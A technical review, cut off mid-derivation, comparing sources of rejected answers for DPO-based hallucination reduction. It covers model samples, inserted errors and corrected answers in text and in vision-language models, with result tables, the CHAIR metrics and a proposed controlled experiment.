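With FActScore as the signal, DPO achieved about half of online training's gain on biographies, but its answers lost far fewer comparisons. With the KLCF reward, DPO was almost as accurate as online training. The main difference was in recall, which online training raised by more than 26 points and DPO by only 3. This may be because the online model could keep producing fuller answers and be rewarded for them, while DPO could learn only from the eight answers already sampled.

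DPO also takes less time to supervise, because researchers score the answers once, before training. In the online runs, scoring with FActScore took about 1,056 of the 1,141 seconds in each training step.

These results support verified pairs, with some caveats. The researchers used the same language model and copy of Wikipedia to rank the FActScore pairs and to grade the biographies, so some of the 4.3-point gain may be specific to that checker. On LongFact, the same pairs raised precision by only half a point. The researchers also had more reason to refine their online method than the DPO baselines.

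### Injected-error methods remain untested by others

Amatya and colleagues cite KnowTuning but did not retest it. The evidence for it still comes from Lyu and colleagues, who developed it. They also tested it on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.3 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 14.2 for their version of FactTune and 12.0 for SFT. But METEOR scores depend on coverage as well as accuracy, so a higher score doesn't establish that the answers contained fewer errors.

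F-DPO and TrueBrief date from 2026, so other teams have had little time to test them. KnowTuning has been available since 2024, and its precision was at most 1.8 points higher than FactTune's. FLAME lost more than that when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it.

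## What do direct comparisons in text generation show?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on biographies that changes only the source of the rejected answer. The closest biography experiment is the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, which changed the chosen answer instead. FENCE's comparison of ranking and correction changed both answers. Experiments on summarisation and error detection come closer, but their results conflict. Inserted errors were sometimes more useful for training than a model's own text and sometimes less, and changing the loss function could reverse which was more useful.

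### Entity swaps against a model's own summaries

The oldest of these comparisons, *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), predates DPO. Cao and Wang trained two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, on news articles with correct and faulty summaries of each. In one version, a program made the faulty summaries by replacing a name in the correct summary with another name of the same type from the article. In another, the model wrote summaries itself, and Cao and Wang kept a summary as a faulty example if the model had given a low probability to the start of a name or number in it.

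A low probability suggests an error but doesn't prove one. BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was right even though the article didn't include his first name. However, no fact-checker confirmed that the summaries kept as faulty contained errors.

Cao and Wang used two losses. The contrastive loss makes the model's internal representations of correct summaries more similar to each other and less similar to those of faulty summaries. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every word in a faulty summary. The table gives scores on QuestEval, which measures whether questions get matching answers from the article and the summary. XSum summaries are one sentence long, while CNN/DailyMail summaries are longer and stay closer to the article's wording.

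| Loss and faulty summaries | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty summaries | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
| Contrastive, name swaps | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
| Contrastive, own summaries | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |
| Unlikelihood, name swaps | 32.90 | 32.88 | 49.77 | 50.43 |
| Unlikelihood, own summaries | 32.01 | 31.66 | 50.82 | 50.92 |

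With the contrastive loss, the source of the negative examples made almost no difference. With unlikelihood training, name swaps did about a point better on XSum, while the model's own summaries did better on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, penalising BART's own summaries also reduced the overlap with the reference summaries from 37.14 to 32.04, the largest drop for any source. One likely reason is that unlikelihood training penalised all the words in the model's own summaries, although most were fine.

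That problem also applies to open-ended writing, because DPO penalises the true statements in a rejected answer along with the false ones. The scores are less applicable, because the models were given the article, the summaries were short, and the number of faulty summaries per article differed between sources. Combining sources may help. On CNN/DailyMail, adding name swaps to BART's own summaries raised the contrastive score from 51.05 to 51.32.

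### How close should the rejected text be to the model's own?

A model's own samples are text to which it assigns high probability. Inserted errors can also have high probability, and Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested whether training on such errors helps. For each scientific document, they made 60 faulty summaries by swapping names and numbers or by having a language model fill in deleted phrases. They then trained a summarisation model, PRIMERA, with a contrastive loss on two faulty and two correct summaries per document, varying only how they selected those summaries.

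The "hard" sets contained the faulty summaries that were most likely under the model and the correct summaries that were least likely. The "easy" sets contained the least likely faulty summaries and the most likely correct ones. The table shows the change in faithfulness after training, in standard deviations.

| Summaries picked | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
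| At random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |

Hard sets did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over random choice came from chemistry. Chemists who checked summaries of 25 papers found 3.24 errors per summary before training on hard sets and 1.90 after. They also ranked the trained model's summaries as slightly less relevant. Every faulty summary was made by editing, so the experiment can't show that sampled errors are better, but it suggests that an editor should insert errors the model could plausibly make.

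With DPO, there seems to be a limit to this. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, always used the reference text as the chosen answer and varied how noisy the rejected one was. Their main tests included ToTTo, where the model describes highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in a sentence. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on half the data. To make rejected answers for the other half, they mixed two models word by word:

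$$y_t\sim\begin{cases}p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t},\,c) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\[2pt] p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the table, *y_t* is the next word or word piece, and *y_{<t}* is the text so far. Only the tuned model, not the base model, is given the table, so a larger α adds more invented detail. At α = 0, the rejected answer is an unchecked sample from the tuned model.

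With α near zero, DPO made both the chosen and the rejected answers less probable, and the model began to repeat itself. With α near one, the rejected answers were so unrelated to the table that the model learned almost nothing from them. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. At the selected value, a measure of how well the text matches the table rose to 51.88, from 46.42 after ordinary SFT. In 125 human comparisons, annotators judged the DPO model's sentence more faithful in 40% and the SFT model's in 15%.

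Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing only the rejected answer under DPO, but its result at α = 0 doesn't show how well verified pairs work. Duong and colleagues didn't check the samples, so many of the rejected answers may have been as faithful as the reference. The method also can't be used for biographies written from memory, because there is no table to hide from the base model.

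Duong and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama with one of CLIFF's editing methods, in which BART fills in deleted phrases. This raised the ToTTo score by only 0.3 points. They used CLIFF's contrastive loss, so the weak result could be due to the loss, the edits or both.

### Adding errors or repairing them

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) follows the group's earlier work on discharge instructions and creates preference pairs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 damages the real instructions, and the undamaged version is the chosen answer. In the second, it repairs instructions written by a small fine-tuned model, and the repaired version is the chosen answer. As in the earlier work, many of the "errors" are omissions or unnecessary additions.

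They again trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The next table shows the results of DPO with GPT-4's edits. The ROUGE-L and medical-term scores both measure overlap with the real instructions. GPT-4 scored factuality out of 10, and the win rate is how often medical students judged the answer more factual than the SFT model's.

| Model and training | ROUGE-L | Medical terms | GPT-4 score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
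| GPT-2, SFT | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2, damaged instructions rejected | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2, repaired instructions chosen | 34.30 | 33.64 | 4.34 | 72% |
| Llama-2, SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama-2, damaged instructions rejected | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama-2, repaired instructions chosen | 34.92 | 32.95 | – | – |

For GPT-2, damaging good instructions and repairing weak ones did about equally well on factuality. With GPT-3.5 as the editor, repairing did slightly better, with a GPT-4 score of 4.44 against 4.24. For Llama-2, damaging helped, while repairing left the model worse than SFT alone. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the small model's mistakes were too simple to teach Llama-2 much. That might explain why repairing didn't help, but not why it made the model worse.

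A more likely cause is that the repairs were bad. A doctor and two medical students compared ten sets of instructions before and after editing. They preferred GPT-4's repaired version only 27% of the time, so by their judgement most of these pairs had the wrong answer marked as chosen. In one case, GPT-3.5's repair removed the advice not to drive for about a month after heart surgery. The edits meant to damage the instructions worked much more reliably, since the judges preferred the damaged versions to the originals only 7% of the time.

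They also tried SALT, a word-level loss that raises the probability of words the two answers share and words found only in the chosen one, and lowers the probability of words found only in the rejected one. With damaged instructions, SALT raised Llama-2's win rate from 60% to 74%. With repaired instructions, Llama-2 still did worse after SALT than after SFT, which fits the explanation that the labels were at fault.

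These results suggest that, in any kind of writing, someone has to check that the corrected answer in a pair is better than the original. They provide little evidence about whether a model's own errors make better rejected answers, because the chosen answers changed along with the rejected ones, and the weak instructions came from a smaller model, so they were off-policy for Llama-2.

### Written falsehoods against failed answers

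In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) report the result that most directly favours inserted errors. They trained small Llama-3.2 models, called HaluCheck, to decide whether a given answer to a question is hallucinated. The rejected texts were false answers from the MedHallu and HaluEval datasets, written to be convincing. For comparison, they asked a language model the questions and used its failed answers as the rejected texts.

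The written falsehoods were harder to spot. In one example about chemotherapy for a throat cancer, the failed answer denies that the treatment has any role, while the written falsehood credits it with a specific benefit. An automatic fact-checker, MiniCheck, gave the written falsehood a 43% chance of being supported and the failed answer 24%.

Pandit and colleagues also sorted the falsehoods from easy to hard for training. They don't say whether the comparison models had sorted data too, which matters because sorting had a large effect. The table shows F1 on MedHallu's medical questions, which combines how many hallucinations the model catches with how often it is right when it flags one.

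| Model | Failed answers | Written falsehoods, easy to hard | Written falsehoods, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.622 | 0.664 | 0.528 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.691 | 0.729 | 0.694 |

(The paper elsewhere gives the sorted 3-billion-parameter model an F1 of 0.759, with the same precision and accuracy.)

When the written falsehoods were in random order, the larger model did no better with them than with failed answers, and the smaller model did clearly worse. If the failed answers were also in random order, sorting the written falsehoods could explain their whole advantage. The smaller model's gain is doubtful anyway, because its accuracy was only 52.7% on a yes-or-no task.

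Even a solid result would only be about detecting errors, because Pandit and colleagues asked the model to judge finished answers and never measured whether it made fewer false claims in its own writing. A model can learn to notice that "Stockholm" is wrong when someone else writes it and still write "Stockholm" itself. The failed answers may also have come from a different model, since Pandit and colleagues say only that an LLM generated them.

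### A fair test

A fair test on biographies would use one base model, one set of prompts and one chosen answer per prompt. The model could write ten biographies of each person, and a fact-checker would pick the most accurate as the chosen answer. Each training set would then pair that same text with a different rejected answer. For Elin Tarvas, the sets might look like this:

| Training set | Chosen | Rejected |
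|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Answer B (9 of 10 claims supported) | Answer A (7 of 10) |
| Editor's errors | Answer B | Answer B, with "Riga" and "1938" (7 of 10) |
| Model's errors, inserted | Answer B | Answer B, with two false details from the model's other samples, such as "Tallinn" and "1934" (7 of 10) |

All three rejected answers make ten claims and have the same precision, so the accuracy gap is the same in all three pairs. A fixed instruction to add two or three errors, like the one in Chaduvula and colleagues' prompt, wouldn't guarantee this. The editor has to match the number of errors in the sampled answer.

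Sampled answers contain the model's own errors, but they also differ from edited answers in wording and in the details they cover. The third set separates these effects by putting the model's own errors into the chosen text. If training on this set works better than training on the editor's errors, the origin of the errors matters. If those two sets tie and the sampled set gives a different result, the cause is more likely to be the wording or the choice of details. For models that work with images, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO (2025)* argues that training against errors from elsewhere leaves the model's own errors largely intact.

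Answer lengths also need to match. In a multiple-choice experiment by Yamamoto and Kawahara, the chosen answers were short and the rejected ones long, and ordinary DPO cut the model's answers from 28 words to 15. Answer B has 42 words and answer A has 49, which would narrowly break the 10% limit that Chen and colleagues used for their DPO pairs, so a real test would need a sample closer in length. Any prompt that lacks a suitable rejected answer in one of the three sets should be dropped from all of them, which also keeps the number of pairs equal.

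CLIFF's reversals show that a loss may suit one source of preference pairs better than the other. Researchers should therefore tune β and the learning rate separately, with the same number of tuning runs for each source, and repeat the comparison with a second loss such as Mask-DPO. They should also track the probability of the chosen answer during training, because the first sign of trouble in Duong and colleagues' experiment was that the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable.

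The finished models would write biographies of people who were not in the training data, and a fact-checker other than the one that ranked the samples would grade the biographies. The results should include precision, the number of supported claims, and the share of claims relevant to the request. Lakara and colleagues averaged faithfulness with a completeness score, but separate scores are more useful here because an average can rise with precision even when the answers lose detail.

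The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the difference in precision between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across biographies. With 500 biographies, the standard error is 20/√500, or about 0.9 points, so a difference of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Each set of preference pairs also needs several training runs.

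## Which source works better in vision-language models?

For models that describe images, training on pairs ranked from the model's own samples has usually removed more errors than training on inserted-error or corrected pairs. But most of these comparisons are between methods that used different amounts of data. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared inserted-error pairs with ranked samples using the same model and prompts. The inserted-error pairs reduced hallucinations slightly more, while the ranked samples made the answers more helpful.

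A vision-language model takes an image along with a text prompt, and its typical error is to mention an object that isn't there. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B described a photo of a cat on a couch and added a dining table, some books and a chair. Checking the image for a table is easier than looking up a botanist's birthplace. Researchers have tried inserted errors, corrected answers and ranked samples on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the results are easier to compare than those on biographies.

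### How researchers count hallucinated objects

The most common measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{descriptions with at least one such object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

If a description mentions eight objects and two are absent, its CHAIR_i is 25%, and it counts as one faulty description in CHAIR_s. A model can lower both numbers by mentioning fewer objects, just as it can raise factual precision by making fewer claims.

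Two common benchmarks use these measures. Object HalBench has 300 test cases. AMBER has 1,004 images with detailed lists of objects. It reports a hallucination rate per description and coverage, the share of the listed objects that the model mentions. Coverage is the counterpart of detail level in biographies.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the reference label was incorrect or debatable in as many as 20. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions with free-form answers, which GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, so it can penalise a correct detail that the reference answer omits. Amirloo and colleagues therefore gave the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o, and their MMHal-Bench scores below come from that version.

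### Inserting errors and provoking them

The best-known method with inserted errors is POVID. It takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data and uses the original answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, adds mistakes to these answers to make the rejected ones. In descriptions, it adds wrong attributes or wrong relationships between objects. In answers that require reasoning, it adds a false detail and draws a conclusion from it.

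POVID makes a second rejected answer by adding noise to the image. The model predicts each word from the noisy image and the preceding words of the chosen answer. Amirloo and colleagues found that this word-by-word procedure can corrupt half of a phrase and leave nonsense. In their replication, adding the noisy-image answers lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.93 to 2.64.

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, create conditions in which the model makes the errors itself. Their chosen answers are good existing descriptions, mostly from GPT-4V, and they build three types of rejected answer:

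- **Distraction.** The model answers using only the 500 pieces of the image with the lowest attention scores, the internal weights that determine how much each piece affects the output. This removes the most relevant parts of the picture.
- **Long answers.** The researchers cut the last two sentences from a good description and have the model continue it, with a phrase that prompts it for more detail. They do this three times in a row, because errors grow more common as descriptions get longer.
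- **Conflict.** GPT-4o-mini rewrites details of a good description so that they contradict the image. The researchers put the false text before the question and reject the model's misled answer. The false text stays in the training prompt, so the model learns to trust the image over it.

Training on about 22,000 such pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 51.2% to 16.6%. AMBER coverage fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%, so the model still described nearly as much of the images.

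*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) similarly combines insertion and sampling. One of its procedures replaces a sentence in a finished description with an opening that falsely says an object is in the image, and the model then completes the passage.

### Correcting answers and ranking samples

In RLHF-V, human annotators fix the mistakes in a model's answer, and the corrected version becomes the chosen answer. The loss weights words differently so that training can concentrate on the corrected parts. HA-DPO has about 6,000 pairs and replaces the annotators with a language model, which corrects descriptions using existing labels for the image.

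In RLAIF-V, the model being trained writes both answers. A second vision-language model checks the statements in each one separately, and the combined scores determine which answer is better. The resulting pairs are close to the verified pairs used for biographies. The published version used 16,000 pairs.

SENTINEL, the method of Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, ranks single sentences instead:

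1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions.
3. Two object detectors look for those objects in the image. The method ignores any object on which they disagree.
4. A sentence whose objects are all present becomes the chosen one, and a sentence with an absent object becomes the rejected one.
5. The chosen sentence joins the description, and the process starts again.

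Both sentences in a pair follow the same correct text, so training doesn't penalise true sentences earlier in a rejected answer. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also ranks the model's own samples, but uses a classifier trained to recognise hallucinations.

### OPA-DPO: imitate the correction first

OPA-DPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, adds a step to corrected pairs. Its designers argue that DPO can hardly teach a model an answer it would almost never have written, so they first train the model to imitate the corrections. The procedure is:

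1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V receives each answer with the image and a reference answer. It scores every sentence for the severity of its hallucinations, classifies each error as a failure of image recognition or of language comprehension, and fixes the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. The model goes through SFT on both the corrected and the reference answers, using LoRA adapters.
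4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model.

The DPO stage has three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{correction}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first trains the model to prefer the corrected and reference answers to its original one. In the comparison with the corrected answer, each sentence has a weight based on its severity score. The second trains the model to give the same good answer a higher probability with the real image than with one that has 30% of its pixels masked. The third discourages the model from lowering the probability of the chosen answers, which ordinary DPO allows.

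The next table shows each stage's contribution, in per cent. For each model size, all training runs used the same 4,800 examples.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate, 7B | AMBER coverage, 7B | Object HalBench CHAIR_s, 7B | AMBER hallucination rate, 13B | Object HalBench CHAIR_s, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
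| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Adding the SFT step roughly halved the hallucinations that remained after DPO alone. With half the data, it still lowered the 7B model's AMBER rate from 26.8% to 15.1%. The full method also gave the model more training than either stage alone, which could explain some of the improvement.

SFT slightly raised coverage and DPO lowered it, so the final model mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image. The researchers describe its behaviour as slightly conservative. The image loss was also necessary to limit repetition. Without it, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

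These results are good evidence that corrected pairs work better after the model has learned to imitate the corrections. They don't show that corrected pairs work better than ranked samples, because the researchers never trained on ranked samples with the same losses.

### Same base model, different amounts of data

Several teams have compared the published methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) is the newest of these comparisons and introduces a method called ViPSy. The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, from three studies.

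| Method | Kind of pair | Pairs or examples | OPA-DPO study | SENTINEL study | ViPSy study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| POVID | Inserted errors | 17,000 | 50.7 | 33.4 | 31.6 |
| HA-DPO | Corrected | 6,000 | 54.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Ranked samples | 16,000 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| OPA-DPO | Corrected, after SFT | 4,800 | 13.0 | – | 8.6 |
| SENTINEL | Ranked sentences | 8,600 | – | 4.3 | 5.3 |

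Ranked samples did far better than POVID and HA-DPO in all three studies, but the size of the gap is much less certain. POVID looks almost useless in the OPA-DPO study, which retested the released model, but it removes more than a third of the faulty descriptions in the other two. OPA-DPO's three-point lead over RLAIF-V disappeared in the ViPSy study, and even in the OPA-DPO study, RLAIF-V scored higher on MMHal-Bench (3.00 against 2.83).

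These methods differ in judge, loss, prompts and number of training rounds, as well as in the source of their pairs. The other differences can affect the results, and HA-DPO's poor result is not typical of all corrected pairs. In Peng and colleagues' table for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, HSA-DPO, which also uses corrected pairs, reduced faulty descriptions from 46.0% to 5.3% with about 8,000 pairs, close to SENTINEL's 3.3%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 6.7%.

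Training that reduces hallucinated objects can also lower accuracy on other tests. On HallusionBench, which includes questions about visual illusions, RLAIF-V lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 35.4%, while POVID, HA-DPO and SENTINEL left it about the same.

### Changing the image to provoke better samples

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own words for both sides of each pair but alters the image. A detector finds an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and a program masks it until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the altered image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention a sink, the image goes into the training set. As in SENTINEL, each pair consists of two possible next sentences, one of which mentions something that isn't in the image.

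The altered images thus select for errors the model makes repeatedly. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, HII-DPO reduced faulty descriptions on Object HalBench to 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for SENTINEL in the same table, and the AMBER hallucination rate to 13.5%, compared with 14.6%. (The table's scores for POVID, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V match Peng and colleagues' exactly, so they may not be a separate measurement.)

The difference was larger on a new test with about 800 altered images. The untrained model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions, HA-DPO in 63.4%, SENTINEL in 38.8% and HII-DPO in 18.8%. That test favours HII-DPO because the same procedure produced both the test images and HII-DPO's training images, although from different photos.

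*P$^2$-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also takes both answers from the model. The model generates the chosen answer from an enlarged crop of the image region that its attention scores mark as relevant, and the rejected answer from a copy of the image with that region partly erased.

ViPSy instead gives the model a list of objects as a hint. An image generator turns the model's captions into new images, and a judge lists the objects that appear in both the new images and the original. The model writes eight descriptions with this list in the prompt, and the judge picks the best and worst for DPO. Training on these pairs lowered hallucination, averaged over the measures of two benchmarks, from 25.2 to 3.7. Pairs sampled without the hint lowered it to 7.1.

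### Same base model, same number of pairs

Amirloo and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, taken from POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked answers from 12 models. The last column gives the percentage of known objects that the model mentioned when describing an image.

| Prompts and chosen answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
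|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V, corrected by people | Uncorrected originals | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| VLFeedback | Lower-ranked answers | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| VLFeedback | Chosen answers with errors inserted by GPT-4 | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| POVID | Chosen answers with errors inserted by GPT-4V | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| POVID | Chosen answers with errors by the model itself | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6 |

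No kind of preference pair gave the best results on every measure. The corrected pairs gave the highest MMHal-Bench score but made the model less helpful and less thorough.

The two VLFeedback rows are especially useful to compare because only their rejected answers differ. Inserted errors did better than lower-ranked answers on MMHal-Bench and helpfulness, but they lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, from 43.2 to 38.0. The lower-ranked answers came from a mixture of models, so these rows don't show how inserted errors compare with the model's own samples.

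The two POVID rows are more relevant to this question. Amirloo and colleagues got the model's own errors by blocking its attention to about 99% of the image, then having it finish a sentence from the chosen answer. If the result was too close in meaning to the original, the model tried again. Training with the model's own errors made its answers more helpful and complete than training with GPT-4V's errors did, but gave a lower MMHal-Bench score. When the model generated the errors during training instead of beforehand, that score rose to 2.99, slightly above the score with GPT-4V's errors.

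These differences on MMHal-Bench are small for a test with 96 questions. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√96, or about 0.2, which is almost as large as the gap between the two POVID rows. The differences in helpfulness and completeness are therefore clearer, and they favour the model's own errors.

Amirloo and colleagues also tested ranked samples from the model itself. During training, LLaVA-1.6-7B wrote new answers to the prompts, and LLaVA-1.6-34B ranked them. The researchers compared this with ordinary DPO on the existing pairs for the same prompts, this time using the full datasets.

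| Prompts | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Inserted errors | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Own samples, ranked | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Both | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Corrected | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Own samples, ranked | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1 |

Ranked samples were clearly better than corrected pairs, mainly because they did less damage to helpfulness and detail. Compared with models trained on inserted errors, models trained on ranked samples scored lower on POPE and mentioned fewer objects, and the difference on MMHal-Bench is too small to interpret. These results conflict with RLAIF-V's large lead over POVID, possibly because RLAIF-V checks statements one at a time, whereas LLaVA-1.6-34B judged whole answers here. Combining inserted errors with ranked samples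 kept most of the advantages of each.

### Does the wording or the error matter?

Peng and colleagues tested wording separately. They had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in all 8,600 SENTINEL pairs and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the result. The rate of faulty descriptions on Object HalBench was 52.7% before training, 4.3% after training on the original pairs, and 4.8% after training on the rewritten ones. The MM-Vet score was 32.6 with the original pairs and 31.3 with the rewritten ones. Rewording the pairs therefore preserved nearly all of the reduction in faulty descriptions. The rewritten pairs presumably still contained the objects that the model had hallucinated. If so, the result suggests that exact phrasing matters less than having the right errors in the pairs.

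Nam and Jeong found a much larger effect when they changed which model wrote the candidate descriptions. They still trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and gave the other models the same hints. The average hallucination score was 3.7 with LLaVA's own descriptions, 11.2 with those by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 15.6 with those by GPT-5 mini. Stronger models probably make fewer and different errors, so LLaVA may have learned little from their rejected answers. The choice of judge made much less difference, since two alternative judges agreed with the original one on at least 95% of the selections.

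Lu and colleagues' method, APASI, inserts errors that resemble the model's own. It first counts how often objects appear together in the model's descriptions. It then takes about a fifth of the sentences in a description, favouring later ones, and replaces each with a sentence about an object that often accompanies those already mentioned. The model writes each new sentence without seeing the image, from an opening such as "There is a dining table". The original description is the chosen answer, even if it already contains errors.

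Trained on 23,000 such pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B made fewer faulty descriptions, with the rate falling from 51.0% to 38.1%. Lu and colleagues then varied the edits while keeping the model and the source data the same:

| How the error was inserted | Faulty descriptions | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.0% | 7.8% |
| New sentence about a typical object | 38.1% | 6.0% |
| New sentence about a random object | 44.4% | 7.0% |
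| Only the object's name swapped | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| New sentence with no object specified | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Swapping a name, the simplest kind of edit, achieved almost nothing, much like the entity swaps in Lakara and colleagues' summaries. Lu and colleagues suggest that the new word often clashed with the rest of the sentence, making the error too obvious to learn from. The version in the last row has the opposite problem, because without a specified object the model may write a sentence that happens to be true, which training then penalises. Even the standard version only checks that the description doesn't mention the new object, so a few of the supposedly wrong objects may actually be in the image.

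Using reference descriptions instead of the model's own as the chosen answers gave the same 38.1%. LLaVA had already trained on those references, so this doesn't test whether an unfamiliar chosen answer would be harmful. With 130,000 pairs, the rate fell to 23.2%, so even well-designed inserted errors needed far more data than SENTINEL's sampled sentences did.

### What may not carry over to text

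A vision-language model has the evidence in its prompt, so a correction from "chair" to "pillow" can teach it to use the image more carefully. A model writing a biography from memory has no such evidence, so OPA-DPO's SFT step could harm it by teaching it unfamiliar facts, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues.

Several of the best methods also depend on hiding or altering the image, which has no equivalent for such a biography. The finding that models learn more from plausible errors than from random ones is more likely to carry over. A model that adds a dining table to a description because the image shows a couch makes a similar mistake to one that names a likely but wrong university for a botanist. But Lu and colleagues note that their method doesn't model false statements about the world, so it remains untested whether the finding applies to them.

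Ranked samples may have a further advantage with images, because object detectors are easier to apply than fact-checkers. SENTINEL can use two detectors to check whether an image contains a chair, and discard the cases where they give different results. Xie and colleagues' fact-checker for biographies mislabels many claims, so it will probably rank more pairs in the wrong order than SENTINEL does.

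Most of the large gains are on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023 that hallucinates in about half of its descriptions. Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four other models. The largest relative reduction in the average hallucination score among these was about a quarter, for Kimi-VL. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score fell only from 9.5 to 8.2. They did not test inserted or corrected pairs on these four models, so the ranking of the three sources on stronger models is unknown.

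## Why would a model's own errors teach more, or less, than inserted ones?

In theory, each kind of error has an advantage. Rejecting an error the model often makes shifts the odds towards the truth twice as far as rejecting one it hardly ever makes. But inserting an error by changing one word in a good answer concentrates nearly all of the training signal on that word, whereas two sampled answers also differ in wording, length and many true statements. Which advantage is larger depends mainly on how closely the inserted errors match the model's own.

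### What DPO does where two answers first differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token *k* in its vocabulary a score *z_k*, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that both answers in a pair begin "She was born in". The chosen answer continues with the true token *t* and the rejected answer with the false token *f*. The log-probabilities of these tokens depend on the scores as follows:

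$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_k}=\mathbb{1}[k=t]-p_k,\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_f}{\partial z_k}=\mathbb{1}[k=f]-p_k$$

The symbol 𝟙[*k* = *t*] is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. DPO increases log *p_t* − log *p_f*, so it subtracts the second expression from the first, and the *p_k* terms cancel. A training step of size η therefore changes only two scores:

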